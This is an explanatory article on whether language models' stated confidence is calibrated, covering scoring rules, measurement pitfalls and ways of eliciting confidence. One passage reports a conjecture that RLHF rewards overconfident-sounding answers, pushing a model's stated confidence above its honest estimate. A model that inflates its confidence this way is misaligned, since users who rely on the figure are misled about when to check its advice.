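# Can you trust an AI model's stated confidence? Calibration when language models give advice

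## What does it mean for an advisor's confidence to be calibrated?

Calibration is the agreement between how sure a source of information is and how often it is right. The idea developed in weather forecasting, and it now matters for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people ask them for advice. Suppose a man who takes medicine for high blood pressure catches a cold and asks a chatbot whether he can safely take a certain decongestant with his medicine. The reply is yes, "90% sure". He then has to decide whether to take the tablet or call a pharmacist first.

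Whether 90% is enough depends partly on him. A mistake could put him in hospital and the call takes five minutes, so he might reasonably want 99% before he skips it. That figure is his action threshold, the lowest probability of the advice being right at which acting on it is worth the risk. But comparing 90% with his threshold only makes sense if about nine in ten of the answers given as "90% sure" are right. If only six in ten are right, he should compare 60% with his threshold instead.

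Questions like his are now ordinary. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults (Pew Research Center, 2026), about four in ten said they use chatbots to search for information, and a quarter or fewer said they use them for medical advice. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reports that people ask chatbots health questions to make their own diagnoses and to understand lab results, among other reasons. Nearly all of them reportedly find the answers helpful, but a wrong answer can seem helpful too.

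### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

An *advisor* is a model whose answer a person reads before deciding what to believe or do. Its *stated confidence* is the probability it gives in its reply that the answer is right, either as a number or as a phrase like "almost certainly". Its *accuracy* is the share of its answers that are right. The advisor is calibrated if its accuracy matches its stated confidence at each level, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, 60% of those it gives with 60% confidence are right, and so on.

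*Overconfidence* is the amount by which an advisor's average confidence exceeds its accuracy. If its accuracy is higher, the advisor is underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on several sets of questions. The models gave their preferred answers 88% confidence on average and got 79% right, so they were overconfident by 9 points. An advisor that is too sure on hard questions and not sure enough on easy ones could have zero overconfidence on average and still be badly calibrated.

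*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its overall level. To see how this differs from calibration, suppose three advisors each answer 1,000 questions and get 900 right.

| Advisor | Stated confidence | Right answers | Calibrated? | Separates right from wrong? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% on all 1,000 | 900 | Yes | No |
| B | 98% on 800, 58% on 200 | 784 and 116 | Yes | Yes |
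| C | 99% on 800, 90% on 200 | 784 and 116 | No, 7 points overconfident | Yes, as well as B |

Advisor A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check, because it is the same for its 100 errors as for its 900 correct answers. With B, checking the 200 doubtful answers catches 84 of the 100 errors. C ranks its answers just as B does, and someone who had seen thousands of them could learn to distrust its "90%". The man with the cold has seen only one, so he will probably take the number at face value.

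Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue for looking beyond accuracy in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, because two models that are both right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one of them flags its errors. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

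### Why one answer cannot show it

If the decongestant does turn out to be dangerous for him, that does not make the 90% wrong. A calibrated advisor gets one in ten of its 90% answers wrong, and this may have been one of them. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) point out in *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the research up to that time, that a probability of 0.7 may have been reasonable even if the statement proves false. But if a person gives 0.7 to 10,000 separate statements and only 25 prove true, when about 7,000 should have, something is wrong with the judgments.

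A handful of cases can't show whether an advisor is calibrated. A calibrated advisor has about a 35% chance of getting ten "90%" answers all right, while an advisor whose "90%" answers are right only three times in four has about a 6% chance. Ten correct answers in a row are therefore some evidence of calibration, but not much. Lichtenstein and Phillips found the same problem with simulated data. Their preliminary result was that an assessor who says 0.2 when she should say 0.35, and 0.8 when she should say 0.7, could have a probability as high as one half of looking perfectly calibrated on a 100-question test. So a user is unlikely to work out an advisor's calibration from a few dozen conversations, even by keeping a tally.

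Calibration also depends on which answers are counted. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who observed in 1949 that one event belongs to many classes and can have a different probability in each. He called this the problem of the reference class. The man's question belongs to the class of everything people ask the chatbot, to the class of medical questions, and to the class of questions about combining two drugs. Suppose the advisor puts "90%" on 800 answers about everyday facts, of which 760 are right, and on 200 answers about drug combinations, of which 140 are right. Overall, 900 of the 1,000 answers are right, so the advisor is calibrated across all of them, but it is 20 points overconfident on questions about drug combinations.

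Narrowing the class until it fits one person exactly leaves nothing to count. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) gives the example of a life insurer who wants the probability that Alice will die within a year. The insurer can count deaths among women of her age with her blood pressure. It could also match on her weight, job and marital status, and each choice would give a different estimate, until the class held only Alice.

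Philosophers disagree about how much the reference class problem damages calibration. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), which is about risk scores, argues that calibration within a group does not tell us what a score means for one member of it. Anyone who knew the right class for each person could look up the probability there and would not need calibration. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* denies that the reference class problem is a problem. Roth and colleagues accept that nobody can know the probability of a one-off event, but they show that people can still contest a model's estimate of it. If two models disagree substantially about many people, we can take a large group on which they disagree and count what happened. At least one model must be wrong about the group's average. If we correct that model and repeat the process, the two models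 end up agreeing about almost everyone, although both may still be wrong.

That seems to me a reasonable standard for a chatbot as well.

Nobody can verify the 90% confidence the man was given, but someone can check how many answers given with 90% confidence to similar questions were correct. If the share is below 90%, he has good reason to discount the figure he got.

### From rain forecasts to overconfident people

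Weather forecasters took up these questions early because they make the same kind of forecast every day and soon learn the outcome. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, proposed attaching a number to each forecast to show how much weight its author gave it. Across 1,951 of his predictions, Lichtenstein and colleagues report that 98.5% of those he marked "almost certain" came true, against 93.8% of those with "normal probability" and 78.7% of the "doubtful" ones. His weights discriminated well, but they were not probabilities, so the results could not be compared with a stated figure.

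*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposes a way to score forecasts that give probabilities. Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and worried that forecasters who knew the scoring system would forecast what scored well instead of what they expected. His method, now called the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the probability and what happened, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving an honest estimate. He tried it on ten real rain forecasts. They scored 0.19, where 0 is perfect. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Some colleagues disliked the method at first, partly, Brier thought, because they were disillusioned by how seldom they could forecast rain with much certainty.

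The forecasters became well calibrated with practice. In 1951, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City overestimated the chance of rain over most of the probability range. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspect this was a natural kind of hedging, since people mind carrying an unneeded umbrella less than getting soaked. In Weather Bureau data from 1967 and 1968, the stated chance of rain in the period just ahead differed from the observed frequency by only 3 percentage points on average.

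In 1962 Oskamp showed 200 personality-test profiles to undergraduates, trainees and experienced clinical psychologists, who had to decide whether each came from a psychiatric or a medical patient and say how likely they were to be right. The undergraduates were right 70% of the time but 78% confident. Oskamp then coached half of them on the task itself, which narrowed the gap by raising their accuracy from 67% to 73% while their confidence stayed at 78%. He coached the other half on calibration, which narrowed the gap by lowering their confidence from 78% to 74% while their accuracy stayed at 68%.

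In the 1970s Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff made overconfidence a research subject in its own right, mostly using two-choice general-knowledge questions. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) report that, typically, people were right on about 75% of the answers they were 90% sure of and wrong on about 20% of the answers they called certain. They were confident enough in those certain answers to bet money on them. Overconfidence was greatest on hard questions, and people could be underconfident on easy ones.

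### What kind of advisor a language model is

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and gives a probability to each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of one. To write a reply, it picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of writing. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet good at answering people.

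Two more kinds of training usually follow. In *instruction tuning*, the model learns from examples of requests paired with good replies. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces replies, a person or a program scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. When the scores come from people's preferences, researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

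The next-token probabilities are one source of *internal confidence*, a probability that researchers read from the model's computation. On a multiple-choice question, they can compare the probability of "C" with those of "A", "B" and "D". When a model writes "90% sure", it generates those words token by token like the rest of the reply, and nothing in that process makes the stated figure equal to the internal one or to the model's accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that either the internal or the stated confidence can be well calibrated when the other is not.

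They also conclude that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even where accuracy improves. Michael and colleagues suggest one reason may be that people prefer answers that sound confident, which RLHF then rewards. Like the umbrella explanation, this is a conjecture in which the audience's reaction pushes the stated number away from the honest estimate. People who rate replies one at a time would also struggle to correct for this, because calibration can't be judged from a single reply.

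### From a wrong answer to a harmful one

A wrong answer does no harm by itself. In the case of the decongestant, there are four links between the error and the hospital:

1. The model is wrong, and the two drugs do not go together.
2. Its confidence does or does not signal this. "90% sure" does not; "55%, ask a pharmacist" would.
3. The man does or does not notice the signal.
4. He takes the tablet.

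The questions below cover these links in turn, beginning with how to measure the second. Users can rarely look up a model's calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of test results but no calibration figures.

The third link depends on *user confidence*, the probability the user gives to the model's answer being right. This can differ greatly from the model's internal confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a made-up question. The model's internal confidence in answer C is 46%, but the user reads a fluent explanation of C and gives it 95%. The right answer is A. Chatbots do not usually display the internal figure, so the user has only the wording to go on.

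On the fourth point, people do not act on everything they read. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people online, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Thirty of the 63 followed the advice and 12 cross-checked it, and both rates were lower than for search engines or health websites. These numbers are small, and the survey did not establish how much of the advice was wrong, so we cannot tell from it how often people acted on wrong advice.

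A low-confidence warning stops an error only if the model gives it and the user notices it and checks the answer, so improving one of these steps can help less than expected. For example, a model might give 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and state low confidence on 60 of the wrong ones. If half the users who get a low number notice it and check, they catch 30 errors. If users act on half of the remaining 70, they act on 35 errors. If the model instead gave low confidence on 90 of the 100 errors, but users still overlooked half of the warnings, they would act on about 28. If the model stayed the same but every user noticed the low numbers and checked, they would act on 20.

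## How is calibration measured, and what does each measure miss?

To measure calibration, a tester asks the model questions with known answers, requests a probability with each answer, and compares the probabilities with whether the answers were right. Five scores for this comparison are in common use, and they can rank the same two models in opposite orders. The tester also chooses how to word the request and how to treat refusals, and these choices can change a score by more than the difference between two models.

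### From questions to a reliability diagram

For ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions by hand and kept them private, so that no developer could have trained a model on them. They asked each model for a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, and told it that 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. Michael and colleagues asked for a probability on every option and took the highest as the model's confidence in its answer. For each question, both methods give a stated confidence $p_i$, between 0 and 1, and an outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

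Suppose two new advisors, A and B, each give 100 answers and get 70 right. A states 70% confidence every time. B states 95% on 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 60% on the other 40, of which 16 are right.

To draw a *reliability diagram*, the tester groups the answers by stated confidence and plots one point per group, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated advisor's points lie on the diagonal. Advisor A has one point, at 70% confidence and 70% accuracy, which is on the diagonal. Advisor B has one point at 95% confidence and 90% accuracy and another at 60% confidence and 40% accuracy. Both are below the diagonal because B is overconfident at both levels. A real model may state 20 different confidence levels, so testers sort its answers into *bins*, commonly ten equal ranges from 0% to 100%.

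### The signed gap and ECE

The simplest score is the signed gap, which is positive for an overconfident advisor and negative for an underconfident one:

$$G=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)$$

A's gap is 0. B's average confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.81 and its accuracy is 0.70, so its gap is 0.81 − 0.70 = 0.11. B's gap would also have been 0 if it had stated 32.5% on its doubtful answers, 40% of which are right, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

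Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids the cancelling by taking the size of the gap in each bin and averaging the sizes:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ are their accuracy and average confidence. B's ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11, and A's is 0.

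So A has a perfect ECE and B a poor one, yet B is the more useful advisor, because only its figures discriminate between right and wrong answers. B could bring its ECE down to 0 by stating 70% on everything, but its users would then have no warning of which answers were more likely to be wrong. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward for calibrated confidence. Its ECE fell, but it got no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, because it had mostly shifted its replies among a few high figures that it used often.

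### AUROC

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of that separation. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(p_{\text{right}}>p_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p_{\text{right}}=p_{\text{wrong}})$$

A perfect AUROC is 1, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A's right and wrong answers always tie, so A gets 0.5. B has 70 right and 30 wrong answers, which make 2,100 right-wrong pairs. In 54 × 24 = 1,296 of them, the right answer has 95% confidence and the wrong one 60%. Another 54 × 6 + 16 × 24 = 708 are ties, and in the remaining 96 the wrong answer has the higher confidence. Each tie counts as half, so B's AUROC is (1,296 + 354) / 2,100, or about 0.79.

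AUROC depends only on how the confidence figures are ranked, not on how high they are. An advisor that states 99% on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one has a perfect AUROC of 1, though few readers would notice the difference. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration. That seems too harsh when a developer has a record of past answers. The developer could use it to relabel B's 95% as 90% and its 60% as 40%, which would make B calibrated, whereas relabelling can't help A.

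B's AUROC of 0.79 might also come entirely from the mix of questions. Suppose the 60 answers at 95% are all about geography and the 40 at 60% are all about medicine. B's confidence then only distinguishes geography from medicine. Someone who asks only about medicine sees 60% confidence every time, so B's AUROC within medicine is 0.5.

### The Brier score, the log score and why honesty pays

The Brier score, first used on rain forecasts, combines calibration and discrimination in one number:

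$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. At 95% confidence, B's 54 right answers add 0.0025 each and its 6 wrong answers add 0.9025 each. At 60%, its 16 right answers add 0.16 each and its 24 wrong answers add 0.36 each. The total is 16.75 over 100 answers, so B scores 0.1675, which is better than A.

Honest estimates earn the best expected Brier score, and statisticians call a rule with that property a *proper scoring rule*. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) give the formal condition in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. If $p$ is the true probability of being right and $q$ is any figure the advisor might state, a rule $S$ is proper when

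$$\mathbb{E}\,[S(p,y)]\le \mathbb{E}\,[S(q,y)]\quad\text{for every } q$$

For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. With probability $p$ the answer is right and costs $(1-q)^2$, and with probability $1-p$ it is wrong and costs $q^2$:

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2 = q^2-2pq+p = (q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The advisor has no control over the second term, and the first is smallest, at 0, when $q=p$.

Squaring the distance between confidence and outcome makes the score proper, meaning that an advisor expects to do best by stating its true confidence. If the distance weren't squared, an advisor with a 70% chance of being right would expect to lose 0.42 by stating 70% and only 0.30 by stating 100%, so it would do best to exaggerate. Expected calibration error (ECE) isn't proper either, since an advisor can improve its ECE by hiding what it knows.

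The logarithmic score, or log score, is also proper:

$$\mathrm{LS}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

A's log score is 0.61 and B's is 0.51, the same order as before. The log and Brier scores differ sharply when stated confidence is near 100%. If B had stated 100% on its 60 confident answers, 6 of which are wrong, its Brier score would have risen only to 0.172. Its log score would have been infinite, because the penalty for a wrong answer has no upper limit as confidence approaches 100%. An unlimited penalty is fair when a confident wrong answer could kill someone, but one marking error can then ruin a score. Damani and colleagues, who use a scoring rule as a training reward, chose the Brier score because its penalty is bounded.

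### Taking the Brier score apart

A single number doesn't show whether an advisor lost points by stating the wrong level or by failing to separate its answers. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts that do. Suppose group $k$ contains $n_k$ answers with confidence $p_k$ and accuracy $a_k$, and overall accuracy is $\bar a$. Then

$$\mathrm{BS}=\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

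Reliability is the cost of stating the wrong level, so here a low value is good. Resolution is the credit for sorting answers into groups with different accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on how often the advisor is right. For B:

- Reliability is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.20² = 0.0175.
- Resolution is 0.6 × 0.20² + 0.4 × 0.30² = 0.06.
- Uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

The total is 0.0175 − 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.1675. A's reliability and resolution terms are both zero, so its score is just the uncertainty term, 0.21.

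*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) repeats an interpretation of these parts that it credits to Siegert. Reliability is how much an advisor's score would improve if it replaced each stated confidence with the actual accuracy of the answers given at that confidence. Resolution is how much better those corrected figures would score than stating the overall accuracy every time. By the standard in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a forecast is useful if its resolution exceeds its reliability term, which is true of B but not of A.

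| Score | A | B | B relabelled (90% and 40%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed gap | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.1675 | 0.15 |
| Log score | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

The scores conflict in the same way for real models. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared the stated confidence of small Qwen2.5 models with the agreement among ten answers that a model gives to the same question. On 842 questions, stated confidence had a lower ECE (0.03 against 0.07), but it had half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). Its ECE was low because it stayed near the models' overall accuracy of 28%, much as A does. These are corrected figures, because the raw ones were far too high.

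The Brier score also has a weakness, because its uncertainty term changes with accuracy. An advisor that states 44% confidence on every answer and gets 2 in 100 right has a very poor ECE of 0.42, yet its Brier score of 0.196 is better than A's, even though anyone would prefer A. Its Brier score is low because its answers are almost always wrong, which leaves very little uncertainty. Stating 2% every time would have scored 0.02. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports these same scores for Llama 3 answering in Chinese. The model's ECE was the worst of any language tested, but its Brier score was nearly the best outside English.

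A model can therefore lead a "calibration" ranking by Brier score partly because it answers more questions correctly. In ConfidenceBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is the most accurate of the 15 models and ties for the best Brier score, but it ranks sixth by ECE.

### Bins and small samples

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on where the tester draws the bins. Suppose a model states 92% confidence on 50 answers and gets 44 right, then states 96% on another 50 and gets them all right. Ten equal-width bins put all 100 answers in one bin, with average confidence 94% and accuracy 94%, so ECE is 0. Twenty bins separate the two groups, and ECE is 0.04.

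In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) measured how much the choice of bins changes expected calibration error (ECE). For one set of GPT-5.2 answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, ECE was 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins that each held the same number of answers. The figures for Llama 4 Maverick were 0.115, 0.145 and 0.078. GPT-5.2 has the lower ECE with each method, but someone who compared its 0.102 from one paper with Llama's 0.078 from another would conclude the opposite.

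Models make the problem worse by using so few distinct confidence values. In Dai and Wang's experiments, each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies, and these were mostly round numbers such as 90, 95 and 100. Most bins are then nearly empty, and a small shift in a boundary can move a large share of the answers into a different bin. Michael and colleagues put answers at exactly 100% in a separate bin, which at least separates claims of certainty from the rest.

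Small samples inflate ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated advisor gives 100 answers, ten in each of ten bins. Ten answers given at 75% confidence can't be exactly 75% right. ECE averages the absolute size of these gaps, so they don't cancel out, and the advisor's measured ECE would be about 0.10 on average, nearly the same as B's. With 10,000 answers it would be about 0.01.

Simulations in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) show that ECE can overstate the true calibration error, and that the best number of bins depends on the sample size. Bins with equal numbers of answers usually gave less bias than bins of equal width. In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, Futami and Fujisawa (2024) derive upper limits on the bias for both kinds of bins, and the number of bins that minimizes those limits.

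ECE can still be useful for comparisons within one study. *Beyond the Final Layer* recalculated its results with 5 to 25 bins, and calibration was much worse in other languages than in English every time.

### Refusals and unreadable replies

Some replies contain no answer or no probability. Michael and colleagues dropped replies they couldn't read, along with 54 in which the model hedged with words such as "maybe", and then kept only the questions that every model had answered. Their set of logic questions from the US law school admission test shrank from 230 to 86. This treats the models equally, but the remaining questions may not be typical of the original set.

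ffrench-Constant and colleagues were worried that dropping refusals would flatter models that refuse the hardest questions. They count a refusal as a randomly chosen answer with 25% confidence, which adds 0.1875 to the Brier total on average. This affects some models a lot: GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time. Many refusals had nothing to do with doubt, since models often declined on copyright grounds to give a particular word from a book.

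The choice would change B's results considerably. Suppose the questions have four options and B refuses the 40 it would have answered at 60%. If the tester drops them, B has an accuracy of 90%, an ECE of 0.05 and a Brier score of 0.09. If the tester counts them as 25% guesses, the Brier score is about 0.13. If B had answered them with the same knowledge, its Brier score would have been 0.17.

### How the prompt changes the result

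Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) audited these choices together in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*. They tested 15 open models, all small by current standards, on five sets of questions. They gave the models each question in five versions: a plain wording, one with the instruction moved in front of the question, one with three worked examples, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with no explicit instruction. Every combination of model, question set and version had 500 questions. After each answer, they used the same follow-up prompt to ask for the model's confidence as a decimal between 0 and 1.

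The share of readable replies varied widely. On a test of whether film reviews are positive, Mistral-7B gave a readable probability in 0.2% of replies under the plain wording and in 94% to 99% under three other wordings. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal raised the readable share on the film reviews to 32%. In the multiple-choice tests, the plain wording told the model to answer with only the letter, which may be why the model failed to give a number afterwards. An average over all versions would have hidden this variation, so Karmakar and Chatterjee report the share for each combination and calculate ECE for stated confidence only where at least 80% of replies are readable.

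The main finding about stated confidence held when the wording changed, although the size of the effect sometimes differed. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, all five of the main models were heavily overconfident whether they stated their confidence as a decimal or a percentage. For four of the five, the signed gap between confidence and accuracy moved by less than 10 points. For Llama-3.2-3B it fell from 60 points to 32, but the 32-point figure comes from the only version of the prompt that had enough readable replies to count.

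Internal confidence was no more robust. There are two common ways to read it from the first token of a multiple-choice answer: take the probability of the chosen letter as it stands, or divide it by the total probability of all the valid letters. Papers call both results ECE, but the two versions differed by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, ECE was 0.891 by the first method and 0.066 by the second.

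Changing how a model is asked for its confidence can change which questions it is more confident about, as well as its overall level of confidence. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. If the number and the labels measured the same thing, they would put the questions in roughly the same order, and their rank correlation would be near 1. It was 0.13, and the correlation between the number and the decision to pass was −0.07.

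In that third format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass earned nothing, so a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above two in three. About 13,000 of the 15,000 numerical replies were 90 or higher, yet in 27% of those cases the model passed, which is inconsistent with its stated confidence. These models had at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent. But even GPT-5.2's calibration depended on the scale. In Dai and Wang's tests, its average ECE fell from 0.08 to 0.05 when they asked for a number from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100.

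### Who decides what is right?

Every calibration score depends on which answers are marked correct, and testers usually leave the marking to a program, which can get it badly wrong. Karmakar and Chatterjee's program looked for the answer at the start of each reply. When a prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, replies began with words like "Let" or "First", and measured accuracy on a set of school science questions fell from 71–90% to 10–20%. They recovered almost all of the loss by searching the same replies for the final answer. Calibration calculated from the original marks would have shown huge overconfidence that didn't exist.

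Milder marking errors can also change which advisor looks better. Suppose a marker wrongly rejects 10 of the 54 right answers that B gave at 95% confidence. B's ECE rises from 0.11 to 0.21, although its answers and stated confidence are unchanged.

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, studied exact-match marking, which counts an answer as right only if its wording is on a list of accepted answers. In their pilot, it marked 42% of right answers wrong. They had used exact-match marks to choose a method for correcting a model's stated confidence. The chosen corrections beat the raw confidence by 0.239 Brier points when answers were marked by exact match, but were worse by 0.103 when people judged the answers.

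One answer from the pilot shows how this happens. The answer was right, with a raw confidence of 100% and a corrected confidence of 72%. If it is marked right, the raw confidence gets a penalty of 0 and the corrected confidence 0.08. If it is marked wrong, the penalties are 1 and 0.52, so the lower confidence scores better. Exact match accepted no wrong answers, so its only errors were right answers marked wrong. These errors all favour lower confidence, so they don't cancel out. On 255 new questions, however, the reversal under human marking shrank to 0.017, too small to distinguish from chance.

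A language model can mark the answers instead, and it can recognise a right answer in unfamiliar words. It also makes mistakes, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that these generally bias the measured accuracy. A judge that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 95% of wrong ones would put advisor A's accuracy at 64.5% (0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.05) instead of 70%, so A would appear overconfident by 5.5 points. The remedy is to have people mark a sample too, use it to estimate the judge's two error rates, and correct for them.

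Manual checks sometimes find few marking errors. Reviewers for Ghosh and colleagues agreed with 195 of 200 automatic marks. In the other five cases, the program had rejected a correct answer to a maths problem because of its format. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a manual review of the 214 out of 500 answers that didn't match the reference wording led to two corrections, which left ECE unchanged.

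Experts disagree on some questions, which leaves no single right answer to check a model against. Testers often settle these by majority vote, so if three pharmacists in five would let a certain patient take a decongestant, "yes" becomes the right answer. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) shows that correcting a model's confidence against such votes pushes it towards certainty on these questions, and that, under simplifying assumptions, the resulting error stays the same or grows as the experts disagree more. A model that stated 60% confidence on many questions like this one would match the experts' views, but would score as underconfident by 40 points.

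## Where does a model's stated confidence come from?

A chatbot's stated confidence, such as "90% sure," is one of four confidence figures that researchers can get from the same model, and the four often differ. By comparing them and tracing how the model computes the stated figure, researchers have begun to explain why that figure is so often too high.

### Four ways to get a confidence figure

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra". One measure of its confidence is the probability it gave to that answer, which a researcher calculates by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Anyone can read these probabilities from an open model (one that people can download and run), but most commercial services hide them. The result also depends on wording, as Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in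 Words*. If a model puts 50% on "Canberra", 45% on "It's Canberra" and 5% on "Sydney", it is 95% sure of the city, but its confidence by this measure is only 50%. Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem because each answer is a single letter.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided the wording problem by asking a second question. They show the model the original question with "Canberra" as a proposed answer, ask whether the proposal is (A) true or (B) false, and read the probability on (A), which they call P(True). This method also requires access to the model's token probabilities. But the model is judging an answer it was already inclined to give, so an error that had a high probability the first time may also get a high P(True).

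Anyone can measure agreement instead, even with a commercial chatbot, by asking the same question in ten separate conversations, grouping the replies that mean the same thing, and taking the largest group's share. If eight replies name Canberra as Australia's capital, agreement is 80%. This takes ten replies instead of one, and a person or a program has to group them. Agreement can't expose an error that the model repeats every time, because ten replies of "Sydney" would score 100%. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The model was wrong all ten times on 36% of the questions, though not necessarily with the same wrong answer.

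The last way is to ask the model how sure it is, either as a number or as a phrase from a list. The list in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) runs from "no chance", for probabilities up to 0.1, to "almost certain", for those above 0.9. Asking needs no special access and takes only a few extra words, so stated confidence is the only one of the four that most users see. But the form of the request matters a great deal. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model that should have been uncertain wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words and in 80% when it gave a number.

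Stated confidence also depends on when the model is asked for it. A figure given before the model starts reasoning can only reflect the question, while one given after the answer can also reflect the reasoning and the answer. *CALIBER* (2026) treats the first as an estimate of the chance that the model will solve the problem, and the second as an estimate of the chance that this particular answer is right.

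### What the early studies found

Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, worked mainly with base models. The largest had 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On multiple-choice questions, its answer probabilities were well calibrated as long as the options had letters and the model saw all of them before choosing. Larger models were better calibrated. But when the model judged its own answers without any examples, P(True) stayed near 50%. With 20 worked examples in the prompt, it became reasonably well calibrated.

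In "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know", researchers trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the predicted chance of a correct answer was 18%. It rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

A model's prediction of whether it will answer a question correctly might only reflect how hard the question is for anyone. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues took two models of the same size, trained on different text, and looked at trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average prediction was 46% on the questions only A got right and 41% on those only B got right. Model B's was 48% on the questions only B got right and 41% on those only A got right. So the predictions did reflect something specific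 to each model, but the difference was only about 6 points on average.

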